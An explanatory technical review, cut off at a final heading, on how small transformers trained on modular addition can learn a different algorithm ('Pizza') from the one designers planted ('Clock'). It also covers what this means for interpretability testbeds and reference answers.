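# Trained toy models that learn a different algorithm from the one their designers planted

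## What does it mean to plant a solution in a trained network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out what procedure the network carries out. Developers design the training process rather than the procedure itself, and they almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

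Interpretability researchers check their methods on toy models, which are small networks they build and whose algorithms they believe they know in advance. The planted solution is the algorithm the designer intends such a network to use. A testbed is a network, or set of networks, used to check interpretability methods. The reference answer is the mechanism the designer records as correct, and the ground truth is the mechanism the network actually uses. These two should match, but in several well-documented cases they differ because training produced a different solution with the same or nearly the same outputs.

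### Inside a small transformer

Most of these toy models are transformers, the design behind today's language models. For example, a single-layer transformer might have to output a number when given three tokens (units of input): 5, 9 and an equals sign.

The network first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on, every position in the sequence has a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Later components compute something from this list and add their result to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) writes the stream after a layer as *h* + *a* + *f*, where *h* is the old stream, *a* is the output of attention and *f* is the output of the MLP layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a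 shared memory because nothing overwrites the old contents outright.

Attention moves information between positions. At the equals sign, an attention head gives every position so far a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of transformed copies of the streams. This brings information about the 5 and the 9 together at the equals sign. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. In many toy models this function is ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. A second set of weights converts the neurons' values into an update that the layer adds to the stream. Without the nonlinear function, the layer could compute only weighted sums of the stream, because a weighted sum of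 weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

At the end, the network converts the last stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and it chooses the answer with the highest score. Every component has only added to the stream, so one can write the logits as a sum with one term per component, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues do in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). We can then ask which components contribute most to the logits.

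The weights start out random. Training measures the loss, which is how far the outputs are from the correct answers (the labels), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This repeats thousands of times. A random seed fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds can reach equally low loss with quite different weights. An ordinary loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how it computes them.

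### Same function, different algorithm

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces those outputs, and many algorithms can usually compute the same function.

XOR is about the smallest example. It takes two bits, *a* and *b*, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum can do this, but two ReLU neurons can, in more than one way:

- Network A computes *n*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*) and *n*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and outputs *n*₁ − 2*n*₂. It counts the ones and corrects for the case where there are two.
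- Network B computes *m*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*) and *m*₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*), and outputs *m*₁ + *m*₂. It measures how far apart the two bits are.

| *a*, *b* | *n*₁, *n*₂ | Output of A | *m*₁, *m*₂ | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical, but the neuron columns differ. In network A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce exactly the same internal values, so which bit was the 1 can't be recovered from them. Network B produces different internal values for these two inputs. Both networks have zero loss on all four inputs, so comparing their outputs there can't distinguish them. Their outputs can differ on other inputs, such as *a* = *b* = 0.5, where network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0.

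Even a simple task can have many solutions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation to a depth of three. The paper also splits a mechanistic explanation into two parts, what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits, and a reference answer can be wrong about either.

### Circuits, ablations and swaps

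A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. In the XOR networks, the circuit is the whole network. Researchers hope that the circuit in a larger network is only a small part of it, and they look for that part by interfering with the computation.

The simplest kind of interference is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (the value it takes on a given input) with an uninformative value and seeing whether the output changes. Setting *n*₂ to zero in network A makes the output wrong only for the input (1, 1), and setting *m*₂ to zero in network B makes it wrong only for (0, 1). Circuit discovery methods automate this by scoring or selecting the components and connections that belong to the circuit. One such method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output.

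The activation can be replaced with zero, with the component's average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and the choice can change the verdict. In normal running, the component's activation may never be zero. Rai and colleagues give a case where the average fails too. If the activations lie around a circle, their average is the centre, where none of them lie. Taking the activation from another input avoids both problems, since the network does produce that value. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large candidate circuits for a task in which a language model has to complete a year so that it falls after an earlier one. The usual ablation-based score ranked the worse circuit of the pair higher in 4.4% of cases with activations from other inputs, and in 53.4% with zeros.

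An interchange intervention is a more specific test, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting a chosen component to the value it takes on another input, the source. In Rai and colleagues' example, the base is a prompt about the capital of France and the source is a matching prompt about Italy. If swapping in a component's activation from the Italy run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component helps cause the answer.

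Interchange interventions do distinguish the two XOR networks. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, each neuron in network A has the same value on both inputs, so swapping in a source value leaves the output at 1. In network B, setting *m*₂ to its source value of 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output that the intended algorithm predicts. Suppose a designer planted network B's algorithm and training produced network A. Of the 16 ways to choose a base and a source, 6 give the predicted output, whichever neuron of A is paired with *m*₂. IIA is therefore 37.5%, even though A's accuracy on the task is 100%.

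Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to a whole explanation. It makes every swap that the explanation implies should not matter, then measures how much performance drops.

### Why build testbeds at all

A circuit discovery method always returns some circuit. Checking whether it is the right one requires already knowing the right one, and nobody does for the models that people most want to understand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that any procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice, and testing this requires known true circuits.

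Circuits that researchers have worked out by hand in real language models are one substitute for a known mechanism. Gupta and colleagues consider them laborious to produce and possibly unreliable, because the analyst may have missed something or included too much. Geng and colleagues call the recorded circuit for each task a "reference circuit" and measure how well it and other candidate circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, without assuming that the reference circuit must perform best. The alternative is to plant a mechanism by constructing a network around it, so that the mechanism is known.

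### Where a designer can plant a solution

The easiest way to plant a solution is through the labels. The designer writes a program, labels the training data with it, and trains a network on the result. Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two such puzzles, a small classifier of handwritten digits and a one-layer transformer that sorts pairs of numbers into two classes. Solvers had to recover the labelling program from the trained network. A looser version is to pick a task with a familiar method, such as modular addition, and expect the network to use that method. Either way, the labels specify only what to output on the inputs they cover, not how to compute it, so two networks can compute XOR differently and both fit the XOR labels.

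A designer who wants more control can write the intended steps into the training objective. Interchange intervention training assigns each step of the algorithm to a component of the network, performs swaps during training, and penalizes the network whenever its output differs from what the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the designer had planted network B's algorithm this way, network A's 37.5% would have incurred a large penalty. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter form of the method to plant different mechanisms for the same task in networks with two to six layers.

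The last place to plant a solution is in the weights themselves. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, translates a short program into weights, so the compiled model executes the program by construction. Because the model isn't trained, it can't learn a different algorithm. But it is also less realistic. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero, unlike those in a trained network, so a method could do well on them for reasons that don't carry over. Setting the weights by hand and then training the network as usual isn't enough either. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network whose initial weights implement an explicit algorithm, and reports that ordinary end-to-end training generally destroys this property.

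Sharkey and colleagues list compilation and interchange intervention training, but not training on labels alone, as ways to make benchmark models with known explanations.

### How the trained network can depart from the plan

Four kinds of departure turn up in the literature.

- Training finds a different exact algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, and some of them averaged two points on a circle where earlier work had led researchers to expect the addition of two angles.
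- Training finds an approximation that fits the labels. The people who solved Casper's transformer puzzle explained how the network sorted its pairs, but argued that recovering the labelling program from it was not tractable.
- Training solves an objective that the designer did not realise had been set. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its good performance to an unintended extra term in the training target.
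- The planted circuit is present, but other components affect the output as well, which is what Gupta and colleagues found in networks that they had trained with the ordinary form of interchange intervention training.

Each case needs a different check. An approximation tends to produce wrong answers on inputs outside the training data. A different exact algorithm makes no such mistakes, so detecting it requires examining the intermediate values. Stray components can go undetected even then. Gupta and colleagues give an example of a network with perfect accuracy in which every planted component responds to swaps as intended, and the fault appears only when one intervenes on the components that were supposed to do nothing. For an unintended objective, the check is to examine the training target rather than the network. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the extra term from the target, the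 advantage disappeared.

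## How do networks trained on modular addition depart from the expected algorithm?

Modular addition takes two whole numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1 and gives the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. There are only *p*² possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. They also have an obvious method to compare with the network's, because there is a familiar way to do the sum with angles.

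### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. The training data held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add pairs it had not seen. The researchers then worked backwards from the weights to an algorithm they called Fourier multiplication, which Zhong and colleagues later renamed the Clock. It has three steps:

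1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number *t* goes to the point (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and the whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers run round the circle in order, as on a clock face. With a larger *k*, each number sits *k* places on from the one before.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles of *a* and *b*, using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
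3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* the logit cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc*, which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other.

Step 2 multiplies a value that depends on *a* by a value that depends on *b*. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't do this, but attention can, because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply the information it brings in. In this network, the weight that each head gave to the first number was close to 0.5 plus multiples of cos *wa* − cos *wb* and sin *wa* − sin *wb*. Two of the four heads multiplied this weight by sines and cosines of the same frequency, which produces the products in step 2. The other two heads only made the embeddings larger.

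One frequency isn't enough in practice because some wrong answers score nearly as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, that wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two logits rules it out. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their logits.

The evidence for this explanation is strong. A sum of five terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Networks trained from four other random seeds used different frequencies but the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of data, and concluded that every network that generalised after training with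 weight decay (which pushes all weights towards zero) used some version of this algorithm. These results gave good reason to expect a Clock in similar networks trained later.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. Their Model B is an ordinary one-layer transformer. Their Model A has constant attention, meaning that the attention weights are the same whatever the inputs, so attention can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them. Both models reached perfect accuracy, and both placed the numbers on circles. Model B uses the Clock and Model A uses a different algorithm, the Pizza. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two models, but its measurements and the rest of its text leave no doubt.)

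The Pizza algorithm starts from the same embedding and then works inside the circle:

1. The embedding places *a* and *b* on a circle, exactly as in the Clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).
3. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its length, which gives |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| times (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))).
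4. The output weights compare this with each candidate *c*, as in the Clock. The logit is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. They can fall on either side of the centre, so their directions can differ by 180°. Doubling the angle turns that 180° into a full turn, so both sides give the same direction. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called "Pizza".

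The two logit formulas differ only in the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is the length of the midpoint. This factor is the same for every candidate *c*, so unless it is zero, it changes how far ahead the right answer is but not which answer scores highest.

### An example modulo 12

On a single circle with *k* = 1, the number *t* sits at an angle of 30*t* degrees. The pairs (10, 3) and (6, 7) both sum to 1 modulo 12. The Clock adds 300° and 90° for the first pair, and 180° and 210° for the second. Both totals are 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

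The Pizza reaches 30° too, but by way of two very different midpoints.

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Length of midpoint | Direction of midpoint | Direction doubled | Clock logit of the right answer | Pizza logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 1 | 0.26 | 15° | 30° | 1 | 0.26 |
| (6, 7) | 1 | 0.97 | 195° | 390° = 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| (1, 7) | 8 | 0 | none | none | 1 | 0 |

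The numbers 10 and 3 are far apart on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. The numbers 6 and 7 are next to each other, so their midpoint is close to the rim.

The algorithm fails on the pair (1, 7) because these numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same happens with (0, 6), (2, 8), (3, 9), (4, 10) and (5, 11). These six pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the network can't use that circle to tell them apart.

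### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Step 3 doubles an angle, which normally involves squares, as in cos 2*t* = cos² *t* − sin² *t*. A ReLU layer can't square its inputs exactly, but it can take absolute values, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Both expressions are 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17.

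If the midpoint has coordinates (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is roughly its distance from the origin times the cosine of twice its angle. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the same expression with sine in place of cosine. For the pair (10, 3), the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067) and the two results are about 0.183 and 0.095. Together they give an angle of 27°, while the exact answer is 30°. Neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 1 is still the nearest number.

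Trained networks use many more neurons than this. In a related network without attention, the researchers counted 44 neurons working on a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain what so many neurons do. They trained 151 constant-attention networks on addition modulo 59 and examined one closely. Each of its neurons worked mainly at one frequency. Ignoring the length of the midpoint, a neuron computes ReLU(cos(*t* + *φ*)), where *t* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 and *φ* is a fixed angle that differs between neurons. The weight from that neuron to the answer *c* is proportional to cos(*wc* + 2*φ*), so the output angle is twice the input angle.

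With the values of *φ* spread fairly evenly round the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

With *t* = *w*(*a* + *b*)/2 and *φ* running from −π to π, ∫ ReLU(cos(*t* + *φ*)) cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = (2/3) cos(2*t* − *wc*) = (2/3) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The network approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron, and the total area is the logit. The formula |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is the same sum with only four neurons, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined, the sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The pattern was common but not universal among networks trained from other seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and in 78 of those 100, the output angles were close to twice the input angles at every main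 frequency.

### How several circles repair the weak spot

No two numbers are exactly opposite when *p* = 59, because 59 is odd, but many pairs come close. Model A handles these pairs by running several Pizzas at once and adding their logits. Its three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On the circles with frequencies 3 and 44, the distances are 0.53 and 0.34, so those circles determine the answer.

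Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embedding to a few circles and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. With one circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero for particular values of *a* − *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, though elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles and doesn't explain the difference. Model B kept 100% accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

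Model A also had three weaker circles, which the paper calls accompanying pizzas. Each one turns at twice the speed of a main circle, so numbers that are opposite on the main circle land on the same spot. In the modulo-12 example, the faster circle puts 1 at 60° and 7 at 420°, which is also 60°, so their midpoint is on the rim. The accompanying pizza gives the answer *c* a logit of −cos(30°*c* − 60°), which is highest at *c* = 8, the correct sum. In general, its logit is −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which helps most where the main Pizza fails.

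Removing these extra circles from the finished Model A lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. The researchers conjecture that the circles form early in training to cover the gaps and that weight decay later shrinks them.

### The evidence that Model A is not a Clock

Zhong and colleagues built two measures to tell the models apart.

Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's response to a small change in the embedding of *a* with its response to a small change in the embedding of *b*. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a*'s embedding depends on *b*'s embedding, and vice versa, so the responses generally differ. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model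 B.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of that logit over all pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A pure Pizza would score 0, because its correct logit depends only on *a* − *b*. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The higher score is harder to interpret. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes how its deviations from an exact Clock are distributed.

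The third piece of evidence is how well each formula fits. With Model A reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%, for each of the three main circles. A Clock formula fitted to a perfect Pizza would explain 81% of the variance, so the 75% is not partial support for the Clock. The 81% follows because the two formulas share the factor cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and the average of |cos *x*| is 2/π while the average of cos² *x* is 1/2, which gives (2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π². *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same 0.81 from artificial Pizza outputs.

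Yip and colleagues then fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their constant-attention network, with all circles in place. The Clock formula fit better, with an *R*² (share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. But this network can't multiply in its attention layer, so it can't be running the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described.

The explanation is a weaker signal at twice each main frequency. It adds a term to the logits of the same form as an accompanying pizza, −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which raises the right answer's logit where the main Pizza is weak and lowers it where the Pizza is strong. The result depends much less on *a* − *b* and so resembles a Clock. Since ReLU(*x*) = |*x*|/2 + *x*/2, the researchers could also test the absolute-value part alone, which the Pizza formula fitted better, by 0.99 to 0.85. The single-circle test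 on Model A would have missed this effect because it removes the other frequencies first.

### What tips a network towards one algorithm or the other

Models A and B are two ends of a scale. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between them by varying the attention rate, *α*, which mixes the network's own attention weights with constant ones. Attention is normal at *α* = 1 and constant at *α* = 0 (the background section of Yip and colleagues mistakenly reverses this). In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of each embedding) with random attention rates. In another, they also varied the width from 32 to 512.

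Most networks with clean circles were clearly either Clocks or Pizzas. Clocks dominated at high attention rates and Pizzas at low ones, with a fairly clear boundary in between. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. The researchers attribute this to wider networks having more capable linear layers while each attention weight is still a single number, so attention contributes relatively less. They also think networks near the boundary could be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

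If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should learn a Pizza even with normal attention. The researchers tried this at width 1,024 and got a Pizza after several attempts. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity 0.995, so by both measures it was at least as clear a Pizza as Model A. This is the most important case for testbeds because the network's architecture didn't rule out a Clock. But it is only one network, and we can't tell from "several attempts" how common such cases are.

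The algorithm a network appears to use could also depend on when training stops. One network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, but the pattern faded and the network ended up as a Clock.

Small changes in how a network combines its two inputs also had large effects. In networks without attention, adding the two embeddings gave very different results from concatenating them. Networks that concatenated them tended to have very high distance irrelevance, which would normally suggest a Clock. However, the paper shows the logits of one such network, and their pattern is similar to a Clock's but not the same. High distance irrelevance alone is therefore weak evidence of a Clock.

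### Most of the networks had no clean circles

The boundary between Clocks and Pizzas describes a minority of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues first discarded every network whose embeddings did not form clean circles. Among networks with perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% of those with one layer passed this filter, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

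The test for circles works on the first four principal components of the embedding, which are the four directions along which the numbers' embeddings vary most. For each component, it finds the single cosine wave that fits best and the share of the component's variance that the wave explains. To pass, a network's four shares must average at least 99.5%. Some of the networks that failed had embeddings that looked like a straight line, and others had looping three-dimensional curves. The researchers left these networks' algorithms for future work.

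Most of the one-layer networks solved the task perfectly without showing the tidy structure on which the Clock and Pizza explanations rest. The two thirds that failed the threshold may still have used something related to circles, because the threshold is very strict. A component that mixes two frequencies equally scores only 50%, even though it consists entirely of the waves that Clocks and Pizzas use, and one such component is enough to fail the whole network. The 34.31% figure also pools all attention rates, and non-circular networks appeared particularly at low rates, so the share among ordinary transformers could differ considerably.

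### "Clock" as a reference answer

In a collection of networks like the one-layer set above, at most about a third would meet the paper's standard for a Clock or a Pizza, and only some of those would be Clocks. If a designer trained one such network on modular addition, saw perfect accuracy and recorded "Clock" as the reference answer, the network would probably not meet the standard for that label.

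The Clock algorithm multiplies in the attention heads, while a Pizza network with constant attention only adds there and leaves the nonlinear computation to the MLP layer. If such a Pizza network were recorded as a Clock, an interpretability method would lose marks for correctly finding no multiplication in the heads.

The checks a designer is likely to try first don't distinguish a Pizza from a Clock. Both algorithms have circular embeddings. A good fit to the Clock formula is also unreliable evidence, because a perfect Pizza reaches 81% and a constant-attention network reached 98%. This weakens part of the original case for expecting Clocks everywhere. In the additional networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, the Clock formula explained between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variance in the logits, which doesn't rule out a Pizza. The evidence for a Clock is stronger in their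 main network because they found the multiplication in its attention heads.

Copying an architecture that has produced a Clock before does not guarantee another Clock. The network of width 1,024 had normal attention and became a Pizza, so each trained network has to be checked. Gradient symmetricity is useful for ruling out a Clock, and low distance irrelevance is good evidence of a Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* adds a sharper version of the fitting test, which measures how much the share of variance explained rises when the Pizza formula is added to the Clock formula. The share rose by 0.19 for an artificial Pizza, but by no more than 0.0012 for the networks in that study, which learned addition modulo 31. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Their logits are therefore very close to what a Clock would produce, although the example of Yip and colleagues is a reason not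 to infer the mechanism from the logits alone.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that "Clock" and "Pizza" networks share one underlying representation, so changing a network's label from "Clock" to "Pizza" may not fully correct the record.

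## Can later analysis establish which algorithm a trained network learned?

A designer who can't rely on training to install the planted algorithm could train the network first, reverse-engineer it, and record the algorithm they find as the reference answer. That answer would be only as reliable as the analysis. Researchers have closely analysed small networks that do modular addition or combine permutations, and on both tasks later work revised an explanation that had looked well supported.

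### A common template for modular addition

Researchers agree that networks trained on modular addition learn circular embeddings, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites seven earlier studies in support. Researchers disagree about the steps between the embeddings and the logits.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to four layers and with constant, trainable or no attention. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they proposed that all of these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

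The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 share no factors, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any number below 91. If an answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers below 91 that leave the same remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

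A neuron can detect a coset if its wave repeats. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, a cosine wave repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, the wave no longer repeats exactly every six numbers, but the numbers near its peaks still get similar, high values. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that scores high at every frequency.

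They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up *m* perfect cosine waves with random frequencies. The right answer then beats every other by more than *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 59, *ρ* = 0.9 and *δ* = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times larger needs only seven. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

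With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide the modulus, so they weren't carrying out the exact theorem.

This account is consistent with the distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. They say that very different Pizza or Clock circuits can compute the same features. The template therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular network multiplies in its attention heads.

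### The disc and the torus

Later in 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, an overlapping team, made the stronger argument that networks with trainable attention and networks with constant attention both build the Pizza algorithm's internal representation.

Their argument starts from what both papers call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU, such a neuron computes

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*),

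where *w* is 2π times the frequency divided by the modulus, and the phases *φ* and *ψ* are fixed angles that differ between neurons. If the two phases are equal, the sum becomes

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*.

Every neuron at that frequency is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all input pairs they fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on four coordinates: cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. These put *a* on one circle and *b* on another, which makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two circles' coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

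The Clock would look different from both. In the example modulo 12, the pairs (10, 3) and (6, 7) have the same sum, so a Clock puts them at the same point, (0.87, 0.5). On the disc they are far apart, at (0.5, 0.13) and (−1.87, −0.5).

The theorem assumes that neurons are simple, meaning that each one only adds a function of *a* to a function of *b*. A Clock can't occur under this assumption because it needs products such as cos *wa* cos *wb*. The theorem therefore rules out the Clock only if the neurons in trained networks are simple, which has to be tested by experiment.

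### Re-examining the Clock network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the Clock and Pizza networks released by Zhong and colleagues and applied principal component analysis to the inputs of the neurons at one frequency. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. A network that added the two embeddings gave the same result. A network that concatenated them needed four components, each explaining about 25% of the variance, as a torus would. The neurons in the Clock network were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which researchers had regarded as a sign of the Pizza algorithm.

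Their phase alignment test extends this to many networks. They pick a random neuron from a trained network and record the pair (*a*, *b*) that activates it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, the pair lies on the line *a* = *b*. They then compare the distributions of these pairs across architectures, using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between constant and trainable attention was 0.0237, or 0.0181 when they used the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak.

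The paper reports these results inconsistently. An appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same two comparisons, though both are still much smaller than the 0.172 and 0.195 between trainable attention and concatenation. The main text describes 703 networks across four architectures, while two appendices give 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The larger total is more likely, since 703 isn't divisible by four.

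The two attention types are similar, but the differences between their distributions were statistically significant, and the networks with trainable attention had slightly more neurons with unequal phases. Those networks were also trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

In the same paper, the researchers recalculated the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had used to tell Clocks from Pizzas. The two attention types overlapped on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, so neither measure can classify every network. The researchers' own figures don't support their description of the two types as very close under all metrics. The distance between the types was 0.208 on distance irrelevance and 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, and their table labels the second a "very strong difference".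 They also conclude in the appendix that both types are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with the main text, where both build the vector addition disc.

### What remains of the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". There are still several ways to defend the original distinction.

The two released networks behave differently. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit of the correct answer depended mainly on *a* − *b* in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. The Clock network's gradient symmetricity was also far too low for a network whose logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings.

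Some multiplication also takes place. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons contain a second term that depends on *a* + *b*, which requires products. They found this term only in networks with trainable attention, which they describe as a weak nonlinearity.

McCracken and colleagues have the best evidence that these products matter little. They replaced the first-layer neurons of their networks with fitted simple neurons, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. This shows that the networks can be accurate without the products, but not that the products do nothing, since two different algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza, can both reach 100% accuracy.

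The conclusion also extends beyond the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, which all used modulus 59. Nanda and colleagues found multiplication in the attention heads of a network with modulus 113, and finding a disc in other networks doesn't refute that.

The released Clock network is probably neither a pure Clock nor a pure Pizza. Its neurons mostly receive a disc, and its attention seems to add some products. A benchmark that used either name as the reference answer would be partly wrong.

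### Permutations and representations

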